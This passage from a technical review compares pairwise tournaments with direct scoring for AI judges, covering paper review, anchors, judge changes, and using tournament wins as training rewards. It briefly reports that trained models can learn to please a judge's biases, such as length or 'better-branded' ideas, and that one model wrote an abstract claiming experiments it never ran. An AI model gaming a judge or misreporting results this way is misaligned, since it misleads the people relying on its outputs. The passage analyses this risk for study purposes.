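The researchers directly tested whether echo changed verdicts, using 500 pairs that couldn't be decided on correctness and had no echo in either answer. They appended three copies of the question and answer to one side and asked o3 to compare the pair again. o3 had originally chosen answer A 65% of the time. It now chose A 29% of the time when A had the echo and 81% when B had it, a difference of 52 percentage points. On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference was only 7 points, and its 95% interval included zero.

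Echo is useful evidence only as long as it goes together with inaccuracy. A developer who fixed the stopping problem could raise a model's score without making its answers more accurate. Correcting for length, formatting and model family changed the rankings only slightly, but none of those terms measured echo itself. The study did not test models that developers had tuned to win comparisons, and it covered only questions with checkable answers. A high score doesn't mean a model is good at the task, since some model comes first even if they all fail.

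### Scoring conference papers

Peer review is a harder test because there are no known answers. Huang and Zhou tested their methods on 232 submissions to ICLR 2025, chosen to cover the full range of reviewers' ratings, and then ran three of the methods on all 11,513 scored submissions. They gave GPT-4o mini only the titles and abstracts. In one method, it graded each paper from 1 to 10. In the Elo method, it judged random pairs, with an average of ten comparisons per paper in the smaller set, and a single pass of Elo updates with K = 32 produced the ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations with reviewers' average ratings.

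| Method | 232 papers | 11,513 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.422 | 0.204 |
| Elo from random pairs | 0.410 | 0.142 |
| Direct scoring in groups of five | 0.388 | – |
| Direct scoring beside three reference papers | 0.369 | – |
| Swiss tournament, scored by record | 0.080 | 0.113 |

On the smaller set, the 95% interval for the difference between direct scoring and Elo ran from −0.13 to 0.15, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. On the full pool, direct scoring averaged three scores per paper, while Elo used 25 comparisons per paper. Direct scoring did better with about a quarter as many calls.

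All the correlations that had been clearly positive fell in the full pool because most of its papers had similar ratings. The standard deviation of the reviewers' ratings was 1.16, compared with 2.16 in the smaller set. In the full pool, a single reviewer's rating correlated at 0.445 with the average of the other reviewers, more than twice the best result for the AI judge, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain why the judge did so poorly.

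### Ordering papers and placing the cut

Tournaments at first seemed much better than direct scoring for accept-or-reject decisions. Huang and Zhou accepted every paper that scored at least 6 and compared these decisions with those from applying the same cutoff to reviewers' ratings. In the smaller set, 97% of direct scores were between 6 and 8, so direct scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had rated below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

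The difference came mainly from where the scores lay on the scale. Suppose reviewers rate three papers 3, 5 and 7, and the judge rates them 7, 7.5 and 8. The order is the same, but a cut at 6 accepts only the third paper on the reviewers' scores and all three on the judge's. Moving the judge's cut to 7.8 accepts only the third. The Elo ratings avoided this problem partly because the researchers had rescaled them to run from 1 to 10, which pulled them towards the middle.

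To separate the two effects, they set each method's cutoff to reject as close as possible to 59.5% of papers, the share that reviewers rated below 6. The table shows agreement with the reviewers in the full pool, excluding withdrawn papers, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Method | Cut at 6 | Cut matched to the true rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.004 | 0.112 |
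| Elo | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| Swiss | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Elo's advantage disappeared, and direct scoring moved ahead by 0.032 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.058). A conference that accepts a fixed number of papers already selects them by rank, so generous grades wouldn't affect its shortlist.

None of the methods was good enough to make decisions alone. Rejecting every paper would have put 59.5% of them on the same side of the cut as the reviewers did, compared with 57.7% for direct scoring with the matched cut.

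### The equal-budget test

Comparing each paper ten times takes five calls per paper, since each call covers two papers. To use the same number of calls for direct scoring on the smaller set, Huang and Zhou graded each paper five times and averaged the results.

| Method | Calls per paper | Correlation with reviewers | Kappa with matched cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 1 | 0.396 | 0.288 |
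| Direct scoring, averaged | 2 | 0.460 | 0.349 |
| Direct scoring, averaged | 5 | 0.482 | 0.296 |
| Elo | 5 | 0.410 | 0.225 |

Direct scoring did better on both measures, but with 232 papers, its 0.07 lead in correlation could easily be due to chance. The full pool provides stronger evidence because it is much larger. More comparisons would probably not have helped much there either, since going from 15 to 25 per paper raised Elo's correlation only from 0.132 to 0.142.

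The Elo update may have put the tournament at a disadvantage, since the Elo ratings after 15 comparisons correlated at only 0.81 with those after 25. Huang and Zhou acknowledge that a Bradley–Terry fit would have been a stronger test, but they can't run one on the same data because they did not keep the individual verdicts.

A single direct score per paper has a different weakness for shortlists, because many papers tie. GPT-4o mini used only five distinct scores on the 232 papers, and 87 papers shared the highest one. Reviewers had rated 61% of those 87 papers at 6 or above, compared with 40% of the whole set, so the top score was informative. But it couldn't be used to pick the best 20 of the 87. Averaging several runs breaks some of these ties.

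### Why the Swiss tournament did badly

Huang and Zhou suggest that eight rounds were too few for 232 papers and that papers may have formed local clusters that never connected into a reliable overall ranking. Scoring papers by their records, without a rating model, also gave coarse scores. In the 14-round tournament on the full pool, 14.8% of pairs had equal scores, and one tied group contained 2,404 papers.

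These problems may not explain the whole result. Coarse scores should weaken a correlation rather than almost eliminate it, and in the full pool Swiss came fairly close to Elo with just over half as many calls. Swiss pairing also did at least as well as random pairing in Georgiev and colleagues' longer tournaments. So the failure on 232 papers is a reason not to score a short Swiss tournament by wins alone, but weak evidence against Swiss pairing itself.

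### Do the scores predict citations?

Huang and Zhou also compared the scores with citation counts for 126 of the 232 papers. The table gives Spearman correlations. The third column shows how much of each correlation remained after controlling for reviewers' ratings.

| Score | All 126 papers | Controlling for reviewers | 74 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ratings | 0.568 | – | 0.430 |
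| Direct scoring in groups of five | 0.380 | 0.304 | 0.330 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.140 | 0.101 |
| Direct scoring | 0.238 | 0.090 | 0.084 |

Reviewers predicted citations better than any AI method. Elo and direct scoring added little to predictions based on the reviewers' ratings. Among accepted papers, from which a conference would choose its best tenth, both methods' scores were only weakly related to citations.

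Group scoring was the exception. The judge sees five papers at once and grades each one, so the method has features of both formats. Its correlation with citations remained clear after the researchers controlled for reviewers' ratings and corrected for 18 tests. But papers listed earlier in a group tended to get higher scores, and 126 papers from one conference are too few to establish the advantage. The researchers describe it as worth testing further.

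The quality of the citation data also affects the comparison. An earlier collection, from a different source, listed 57% of the papers it covered as uncited, compared with 8% in the later data for the same period. In the earlier data, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.189 with citations, about the same as Elo's 0.201, so the judge appeared to match the reviewers. Organisers who validate scores against citations should first check how well the database covers recent papers.

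The study is also limited to one conference in one year, and its only judge for the full pool was GPT-4o mini, which is now far behind the best models. On the smaller set, group scoring did best with gpt-oss-120b and Swiss did best with Llama 3.3 70B, although no method worked well with Llama. Replacing abstracts with AI-written summaries of the full papers lowered the correlations, but those summaries lost information, so the study doesn't show how well a judge could do with complete papers.

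### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, pairwise comparison and direct scoring mostly gave similar rankings when the judge was reasonably capable. The studies differed much more in how well any method matched the outside evidence.

One reason is that the scores are based on different amounts of data. In the accuracy study, each model took part in at least 1,000 comparisons on every benchmark, spread over many questions, while a paper in the smaller ICLR set had about ten. If the strengths of those papers have a standard deviation of 1, ten random comparisons give an expected reliability of about 0.64, which alone would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.8.

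Averaging over many questions also cancels most of the judge's errors on single answers, but a paper has only one abstract. If the judge overrates a fashionable topic or misses a weak experiment that the abstract doesn't mention, the same error can affect every comparison involving that paper.

The outside evidence also differs, because an answer to a factual question is usually right or wrong, but reviewers disagree about the same paper. The models on SimpleQA ranged from about 4% to 54% accuracy, which made many pairs easy to order, while most papers in the full ICLR pool had similar ratings.

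The organisers should therefore look for tests on single items with a realistic spread of quality, even if the results look less impressive than those for ranking models. Huang and Zhou similarly recommend reporting agreement on a sample with the same distribution of ratings as the real pool.

### Evidence from proposals, conversations and chatbot answers

Ding and colleagues ranked research proposals for three neutron-scattering instruments. Spearman correlations with the human rankings were typically about 0.6, but varied from 0.2 to 0.8. After the team removed the 10% of proposals with the largest disagreements, which is bound to raise agreement, the correlations were at least 0.5 in every application round.

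The team also checked whether highly ranked proposals led to more publications. A ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5 on their measure. The AI ranking scored 0.48 for one instrument and 0.54 for another, and the human rankings scored 0.47 and 0.51. The AI did no worse than people, but neither ranking clearly predicted publications. The AI was hundreds of times cheaper, at about half a cent per comparison. Ding and colleagues call pairwise comparison "logically superior" to individual scoring, but they didn't test the model on direct scoring, so their results don't support that claim.

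The *RankJudge* benchmark uses pairs of conversations in which one conversation has a deliberate flaw. Tang and colleagues had 21 judges compare 100 of these pairs and also grade each conversation separately from 1 to 10. The two formats ranked the judges similarly but not identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.809. The strongest judge graded the better conversation more than 4 points higher on average, while the weakest three separated the two by less than 1 point. A judge that is good at one format may be less good at the other, so organisers should test candidates in the format they plan to use.

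Sood (2026) argues in *From Scores to Signs* that judges are better at comparing than at measuring. A small OpenAI model graded 480 chatbot answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. But when the small model gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because these comparisons came from the direct scores. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.39 implies agreement on about 63% of pairs. When Sood counted ties as half right, the agreement was 64%. The higher figure leaves out tied pairs, which were common because 61% of the answers had the same score. The example shows that poorly spread grades can still contain a useful order, as in Huang and Zhou's study, but not that asking the judge to compare answers would improve that order.

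Georgiev and colleagues found that their pairwise judge agreed with human annotators on mathematical relevance more often than a judge that graded each document separately. The best format probably depends on the task as well as the judge.

### When to compare and when to grade directly

Direct scoring is the better starting point when a capable judge has clear criteria and the pool is large. It needs no pairing scheme or rating model, and all the calls can run at once. It is also necessary when the decision depends on an absolute standard, as Sood notes for safety thresholds, because a tournament produces a winner even if every item is unacceptable. The organisers should grade each paper several times and average the grades, then set the cutoff by rank or from papers with known outcomes.

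Pairwise comparison is worth the extra calls when direct scores bunch together even after averaging, or when the judge is too weak to grade answers reliably. It also suits relative questions, such as whether a new chatbot beats the old one. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* argues that comparisons hold up better than grades when the model or prompt changes, because they don't depend on a stable scale. They have this advantage only if the judge's preferences stay consistent.

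The organisers could also grade every paper first and compare only those near the cut, although those pairs are the hardest to judge. Combining the formats doesn't guarantee better results. When Huang and Zhou averaged direct and Elo scores for the full pool, the correlation with reviewers rose only from 0.204 to 0.211, which could be chance.

A pilot on papers that reviewers have already rated would give a more relevant answer than any published study. Both formats should get the same budget, with repeated grades for direct scoring and a Bradley–Terry fit for the comparisons. The pilot also has to be large enough, because with 232 papers the difference between two correlations was uncertain by about ±0.14. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly 930 papers, which should be affordable with a small model, since Huang and Zhou's 259,035 calls on the full pool cost only about $30.

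## Setting thresholds and comparing scores across pools

Suppose the scores have passed all these checks, and the organisers want to accept only papers above a certain standard, or reuse this year's cutoff next year. The scores alone can't support either decision, because they place each paper relative to the others in its pool. They don't show whether the best paper is good or whether it would beat a paper from another pool.

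### Why a score has no fixed zero or unit

Because the zero point is arbitrary, a stronger pool doesn't get higher scores. If next year's submissions were all much better but equally spread out, their fitted scores would look the same as this year's, because the judge would compare them only with one another.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean an item is bad, either. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, rank systems that translate between Japanese and English. When they had a judge grade translations from 1 to 5, 87.5% of a very small model's translations got at least a 3, meaning adequate. They note that such models still tend to lose direct comparisons with larger ones, whose translations are more polished.

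Stretching the scores to run from 1 to 10 makes them look like grades but adds no information. The weakest paper always gets 1 and the strongest 10. The table shows the stretched scores of papers A, B and C from the running example, before and after adding a very weak paper, D.

| Paper | Elo points | Stretched, without D | Stretched, with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 241 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B | 120 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
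| C | 0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| D | −400 | – | 1.0 |

Adding D raises C's score from 1.0 to 6.6, so a threshold of 6 would now accept C even though the judge's assessment of C has not improved.

The size of a score unit depends on the judge. If a judge prefers one paper to another 70% of the time, the model puts them 147 Elo points apart. If a sharper judge prefers the same paper 90% of the time, the gap is 382 points. A rule such as "accept every paper within 200 points of the best" could accept a paper with one judge and reject it with the other, even if both judges rank the pool identically. Models that estimate each judge's sharpness can put several judges' scores on the same scale, but only if the judges have compared some of the same items.

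### Accepting a fixed share

A conference with room for 716 papers can accept the 716 with the highest scores. This uses only the order of the scores, so their zero point and unit don't matter. The same is true of the matched cutoffs in Huang and Zhou's ICLR study.

The same approach works with several grades. *Pairwise Comparison Tools for Large Language Model-Based Writing Evaluation* (Mercer, 2026) documents pairwiseLLM, a software package for scoring student writing. A user can ask for 20% of texts in the lowest grade, 50% in the middle and 30% at the top, and the package places the cutoffs at the matching percentiles. Mercer warns that reproducing a past distribution of grades doesn't show that human raters would agree with the new grades.

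Accepting a fixed share also hides changes in the quality of the pool. If weak submissions double the pool's size, accepting the top tenth lowers the standard.

### Anchors at the standard

To keep the standard the same across pools, the organisers can add anchors to each pool, such as ten earlier papers that reviewers agreed only just deserved acceptance. The judge compares the anchors with the new submissions like any other papers, and their average fitted score becomes the cutoff. Because the cutoff and the papers' scores come from the same fit, the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect which papers pass. The organisers can also tell when no submission scores above the cutoff.

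With 28 comparisons, each anchor's score has a standard error of about 76 Elo points, so the average of ten anchors has a standard error of about 24. The anchors should cover several topics, or the cutoff may reflect how the judge scores one field.

### Mapping strengths to grades

If reviewers grade a sample of the pool, the organisers can fit a map from strengths to grades. The basic version in pairwiseLLM is an ordinal regression:

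log-odds that a paper's grade is k or lower = τk − βz

Here z is the paper's strength, measured in standard deviations from the average of the graded sample. β measures how strongly grades rise with strength, and each τₖ sets the boundary above grade k. Suppose the grades are reject, accept and outstanding, and the fit gives β = 2, τ₁ = 1 and τ₂ = 4.

| z | Reject | Accept | Outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
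| 0 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| 2 | 5% | 45% | 50% |

A paper at z = 0.5 has an even chance of a reject grade, so the organisers might accept every paper above that point, however many that is. If the judge's scores were only weakly related to the reviewers' grades, β would be close to zero, every paper would get nearly the same probabilities, and the organisers would know not to use the map.

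A second version replaces the straight line with a curve that can bend but never falls. Both versions need at least one example of every grade, so the sample should cover the whole range of scores. The package treats the fitted strengths as exact, which understates the map's uncertainty, especially when each paper has few comparisons.

The map applies only to the pool that produced it. To use it next year, the organisers have to put the new scores on the old scale.

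### Linking two pools through shared anchors

Suppose last year's tournament and this year's both included papers P and Q.

| Anchor | Last year's score | This year's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| Q | −40 | −120 | 80 |

Both anchors score 80 points lower this year, although their texts haven't changed. This year's pool is therefore about 80 points stronger on average, and adding 80 to each new score puts it on last year's scale. Last year's cutoff of 220, which about a tenth of the papers exceeded, becomes 140 this year. If this year's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 174 points (1 unit of log-odds), about 21% of the new papers meet the old standard.

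Suppose Q scores −220 this year instead of −120. P still gives a correction of 80 points, but Q gives 180. P's correction gives a cutoff of 140, which 21% of papers exceed, and Q's gives a cutoff of 40, which 41% exceed. Averaging the two corrections gives a cutoff of 90, which 30% exceed.

The 100-point gap between the two corrections may be chance, because with 28 comparisons per anchor a year, their difference has a standard error of about 150 points. The average correction has a standard error of 76 points. Raising the cutoff by that amount would reduce the share above it to 17%, and lowering it by the same amount would increase the share to 47%. Two anchors are therefore far too few. Using fifty would reduce the standard error to about 15 points and take only 1,400 extra comparisons this year.

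If the anchors' scores are precise but still disagree, Q may have dated badly or P may have aged unusually well. The unit may also have changed, since a sharper judge could widen the gap between the anchors from last year's 280 points to this year's 380. In that case the organisers should multiply this year's scores by 280/380 and add 122, which makes both anchors match their scores from last year and puts the cutoff at 133. A third anchor that scored 100 last year would help to identify the cause. It should score about 20 this year if only Q has moved, −80 if only P has moved and −30 if the scale has stretched.

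### Comparing papers across pools

The organisers can also fit each pool separately and then have the judge compare papers from one pool with papers from the other, instead of repeating anchors in both tournaments. pairwiseLLM uses these comparisons to estimate a single number to add to one pool's scores. Its simplest method keeps the gaps within each pool fixed and leaves the uncertainty in those gaps out of its margin of error, while two other methods include it. All three assume that both pools' scores are in the same unit, so the organisers should use the same judge and prompt throughout.

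They should also keep some cross-pool comparisons out of the fit to test it. An earlier version of the package, described in pairwiseLLM's *Design*, did this automatically. It could stop collecting comparisons only if the average squared error of its predicted probabilities on the held-out pairs was 0.19 or less. Predicting 50% every time would give an error of 0.25.

A precise link can still be biased. In *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020) split a school mathematics exam into two halves. The 16,345 pupils who took both halves scored an average of 5.0 marks lower on the second. Six experienced markers then compared 300 pairs of scripts, each pair containing one pupil's first half and another pupil's second half. All six made some allowance for the harder questions, but their judgments implied a difference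 of only 3.4 marks, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 4.3. Benton and colleagues conclude that more judgments would not correct this underestimate. They suggest using such comparisons to check whether grade boundaries set by statistical methods are plausible.

An AI judge could have a similar bias between years. If it marks down older papers because their methods look dated, this year's pool will seem stronger than it is.

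### A frozen reference set

JP-TL-Bench avoids linking new pools by comparing every candidate with the same 20 translation models. Lin and Lensenmayer chose these anchors from nearly 200 models so that their win rates ran from about 2% to 96% in roughly even steps. They score a new candidate as follows:

1. The candidate translates 70 passages.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each translation with the 20 anchors' stored translations of the same passage. This takes 1,400 comparisons and costs about $7.
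3. The software adds the results to the stored comparisons among the anchors and fits the Bradley–Terry model to those 21 models.
4. It converts the candidate's strength to a score from 0 to 10, using 10 × σ(θ − average θ).

Each candidate's score is fitted without using other candidates' results, so adding candidates later can't change it. On an ordinary leaderboard, each new model can shift the ratings of all the others.

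Step 4 avoids the problem with stretching because it doesn't force any model to either end of the scale. But it shrinks score differences near the ends, so the difference between 9.94 and 9.99 corresponds to about 310 Elo points, while the difference between 5.00 and 5.05 corresponds to about 3. The strengths are therefore better for comparing strong systems.

The same design would work for papers, as Verhavert and colleagues' reference sets of student work show, but it takes more calls than random pairing within the pool. Each comparison involves only one new paper instead of two, so 28 comparisons for each of 7,158 papers would take about 200,000 calls instead of 100,000.

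### When the anchors become too weak

A frozen anchor set gets worse at distinguishing the best systems as systems improve. On translation into Japanese, Gemini 3 Pro won 97.5% of its 680 comparisons with the JP-TL-Bench anchors and Gemini 3 Flash won 97.3% of its 680, a difference of one or two wins. Both models score 9.99. At these win rates, a comparison provides at most about a tenth as much information as an even match, so the benchmark can show that both models are very good but not which is better.

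Organisers can watch for this by tracking how often two systems get different results against the same anchor. In a study of 22 anchors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, this happened in 45% of cases with the worst anchor and 61% with the most informative one. This percentage accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well each anchor's ranking matched the full round robin.

The remedy is to add stronger anchors before the old ones stop working. The judge should compare the new anchors with the old ones, so that a single fit can score both. JP-TL-Bench uses version numbers to show which scores are comparable. Scores stay comparable after a patch that only fixes data errors, and roughly comparable after a minor version that adjusts the set. A major version starts a new scale.

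### When the judge or prompt changes

A new judge can change the scores even if every item stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judge calls, found that a replacement can change the overall level of the scores, what the judge rewards and how finely it separates items, each independently of the others. It recommends testing the new judge on frozen anchors from the same field before using it for anything important:

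- If only the level has moved, convert the scores with a fitted correction.
- If the anchors have changed order, score the old items again. A single conversion formula can't restore the old order.
- If the new judge can't separate the anchors, don't use its scores.

Pairwise judges largely avoid the first problem, because a judge that becomes stricter towards both items still gives the same verdict, but they can still change the order or the unit.

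A new judge also has to redo the comparisons within a frozen reference set. JP-TL-Bench reuses stored verdicts among its anchors, so using a new judge only for new candidates would fit one scale to two judges' verdicts. Repeating all 14,002 anchor comparisons would cost about $66 at late-2025 prices.

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7 on four datasets. Only the step from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen3 model brought a robust gain. The organisers therefore have little reason to switch judges during a tournament.

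Changing a judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing its model. To imitate an unannounced change in a direct-scoring judge, *Who Drifted* (2026) kept the same model but told it to penalise every error and choose the lower of two adjacent scores when unsure. In a pairwise prompt, new criteria can change the ranking, and allowing ties can change the scale, because counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gaps between scores.

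### What to record and rerun

The following records would let someone else reproduce a score or work out why it changed. Most come from the JP-TL-Bench checklist.

- The exact judge version, provider, prompt and sampling settings.
- The version of the anchor set, with the anchors' texts, strengths and standard errors.
- The pairing and fitting code, including the penalty and the treatment of ties.
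- Every verdict, with the order of the two items, and any verdicts that were missing or removed.
- For systems, the model version and the settings that produced the answers.

Before each tournament, and after any change to the judge or prompt, the organisers should rerun a fixed set of anchor pairs in both orders. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the verdicts must come from the judge, the prompt or chance. The organisers can measure chance by running the old judge twice. If the two runs disagree on 10% of 300 pairs and the new judge disagrees with the old one on 20%, the judges differ by more than chance. The organisers should run this test before the provider withdraws the old judge.

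## Using tournament scores to select outputs and train models

A developer can use a tournament to choose among answers a model has just written, or to train the model to write better ones. Both uses favour answers that the judge overrates, but training does so more strongly because the model can learn to produce more of whatever the judge prefers.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

*OpenDeepThink* applies this to programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the solutions and also judges them, without seeing any test results. With the paper's main settings, the system works as follows:

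1. The model writes 20 solutions.
2. The judge compares each solution with four random others and writes a one-sentence comment on each side.
3. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks the solutions. The system drops the bottom five and keeps the top five unchanged.
4. The model also rewrites the top 15 in the light of the judge's comments, which brings the pool back to 20.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 twice more.
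6. The judge compares each remaining solution with ten others, and a new fit picks the one to submit.

This takes about 285 calls per problem, or roughly 27 minutes if the calls within each step run in parallel. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Solution submitted | All 192 problems | 64 hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random first attempt | 61 | 11 |
| Top-ranked first attempt | 72 | 23 |
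| Random final solution | – | 36 |
| Top-ranked final solution | 83 | 50 |

On the hardest problems, rewriting raised the success rate of a randomly chosen solution by 25 percentage points, and choosing the top-ranked solution added another 14. On the 73 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, the improvement over a random first attempt was equivalent to 405 Elo points. This rating is based on the known difficulty of the problems solved, so it doesn't depend on the judge.

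The evidence that pairwise judging was responsible is weaker than it first appears. The judge picked the correct solution in 86% of 500 pairs that contained one correct and one wrong solution. When it marked each solution separately, it got both marks right in only 59% of pairs. But in most of the other pairs it accepted both solutions, which left a tie. If ties were broken at random, separate marking would have picked the correct solution in about 79% of pairs.

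Another method with a similar budget had the model revise each solution six times on its own, then used eight direct votes per solution to choose one. It solved 41% of the hardest problems, compared with 50% for the tournament. Its solutions were also slightly weaker before selection: one picked at random succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 36% for the tournament method.

The same approach did worse on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. After two rounds of selection and rewriting, the accuracy of the top-ranked answer fell from 58.5% to 54.3%, although a majority vote among the answers became more accurate. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics but fell from 75% to 50% in humanities and social sciences, a difference of only two questions out of eight. The pattern still fits the paper's explanation that repeated selection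 amplifies errors when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The tournament in Google's Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) use a tournament to develop research hypotheses in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. Co-Scientist is a group of cooperating AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The judge compares leading hypotheses through a simulated scientific debate of several turns, and the rest in a single turn. It more often compares hypotheses that are similar to each other, and gives priority to new and highly rated ones.

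Other agents write new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. These enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a revision has to beat the original to displace it. The system also summarises recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the agents' prompts for the next round.

To check whether higher ratings meant better answers, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. They grouped its answers into bands of 50 Elo points and found that accuracy tended to rise with the rating. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. Because questions vary in difficulty, they also had Gemini answer each one 32 times to show how hard the questions in each band were.

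Research hypotheses have no answer key, and the evidence that tournaments improve them is weaker. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. But the same tournament supplied both the ratings and the criticisms that guided the revisions, so the ratings could have risen because the hypotheses matched the judge's preferences better. On 11 of the goals, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but random rankings would give every system an average of about 2.5.

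Oncologists also chose five existing drugs from the 30 top-ranked proposals for treating a type of leukaemia, and the team tested them in the laboratory. Three inhibited leukaemia cells, which shows that the top-ranked proposals included useful ideas. To show that the ratings helped to find those ideas, the team would also have had to test drugs with low ratings.

### Why the winner's score is too high

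Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers, and each fitted score has a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds. The largest of 100 random errors is about 2.5 standard errors on average, so the top answer will appear 1.25 log-odds above average, or 218 Elo points. Its score would imply that it beats an average answer 78% of the time, but the true rate is 50%.

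If the answers differ in true strength, the winner is usually better than average, but its score still overstates its lead. The table assumes that true strengths are normally distributed and gives average leads over the pool in Elo points.

| Standard deviation of true strengths | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 308 | 154 | 218 |
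| 1.0 | 487 | 390 | 436 |

Running fresh comparisons for the finalists reduces the overestimate of the winner's score. Suppose the ten leading answers each get 64 even comparisons with opponents of known strength, and the developer scores them from those verdicts alone. The standard error of each score falls to 0.25. If the ten are equally good, the best score among them will be about 67 points above their average. A final batch of comparisons for the winner alone would remove that remaining overestimate. The developer can still use the earlier verdicts to help choose the winner, but shouldn't count them towards its reported score.

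*OpenDeepThink* ends with a new round of this kind. The share of the hardest problems solved rose from 42% before the last rewrite to 50% after the ten-opponent round. The paper attributes the gain to the extra comparisons, but some of it may have come from the rewrite.

Fresh comparisons by the same judge repeat its biases, so using a different judge for the finalists gives some extra protection.

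### Turning win rates into rewards

Tong and colleagues used their citation-trained judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a paper and proposes a follow-up idea in the same form. No answer key exists for this task. Their method, comparison-based GRPO, keeps the training algorithm they used for the judge but replaces the reward for a correct answer with a win rate:

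1. The model writes a group of ideas in response to one paper.
2. The judge compares every pair of ideas in the group.
3. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. As before, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation to get each idea's weight in training.

A group of four needs six comparisons. Suppose A beats all three others, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373.

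| Idea | Wins | Reward | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

If B, C and D instead formed a cycle, each would have one win and a weight of −0.58, and A's weight would be +1.73. Win counts are enough in any round robin, so the method needs no rating model.

The average reward is 0.5 in every group, however good the ideas are, so a developer can't tell from the rewards whether the model is improving. To find out, the developer has to compare the model's ideas with those of an earlier version.

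Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how large the differences are. In a group of four, the ideas can't all have the same number of wins, because each would need one and a half. Even a judge that picks winners at random therefore produces weights of the usual size. Those random weights mostly cancel over thousands of groups, but a slight, consistent preference for longer ideas doesn't, and it has the most influence when the ideas in a group are equally good.

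### What Scientific Thinker gained

Tong and colleagues trained two versions of Scientific Thinker, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. The 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge compared every pair of ideas in each group of eight, making 28 comparisons per group.

Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared each trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training and decided the winner by majority vote. The comparisons used 200 papers from the training period and 200 later ones. The larger trained model won 81.5% of comparisons on the first set and 83.0% on the second, while the smaller one won 76.5% and 76.0%. Against the three evaluating models' own ideas, the larger model's average win rate rose from 30.3% to 54.2% on the first set.

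Much of the gain didn't depend on the judge's citation training. When the team used the judge's base model, without citation training, to train the larger model, the larger model still beat its starting version in 73.0% of comparisons on the first set and 70.5% on the second. Citation training added 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that no human compared the ideas and that nobody carried them out. The three models that evaluated the ideas had not supplied the training rewards, which is a useful safeguard. But they received the same prompt as the training judge, so they were also asked which of two papers had more citations. Their majority vote was 84.4% accurate on real pairs of papers, but it could be less accurate on ideas written to win such comparisons.

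In one published example, the trained model, Scientific Thinker, wrote an abstract reporting successful experiments in mathematics, coding and science with a method it had only just proposed. The untrained model's abstract did the same, so training didn't cause this. Gemini 3 Pro preferred Scientific Thinker's idea partly because it was "better-branded", which may well attract citations but doesn't make the idea more likely to work.

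### Cheaper tournaments as rewards

A round robin takes a lot of compute when the answers are long and training requires thousands of groups of answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five tournament designs as sources of rewards for a travel-planning model. For each request, the model wrote eight answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-Max, compared pairs of them in both orders. The training algorithm turned each answer's rank into a reward between 0 and 1.

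Their preferred design is a seeded knockout. The model writes one of the eight answers without random sampling, and the judge compares the other seven with it to determine the seeds. The strongest seed meets the weakest in the first round, which keeps good answers from eliminating each other early. An answer's rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores from earlier comparisons break ties. This takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. With groups of 16, it takes 30 instead of 120.

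The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat stored answers from stronger commercial models. The last column averages the four other task types, such as planning routes and day trips.

| Tournament | Comparisons per group | Win rate, all tasks | Place search | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| All against one baseline | 7 | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
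| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

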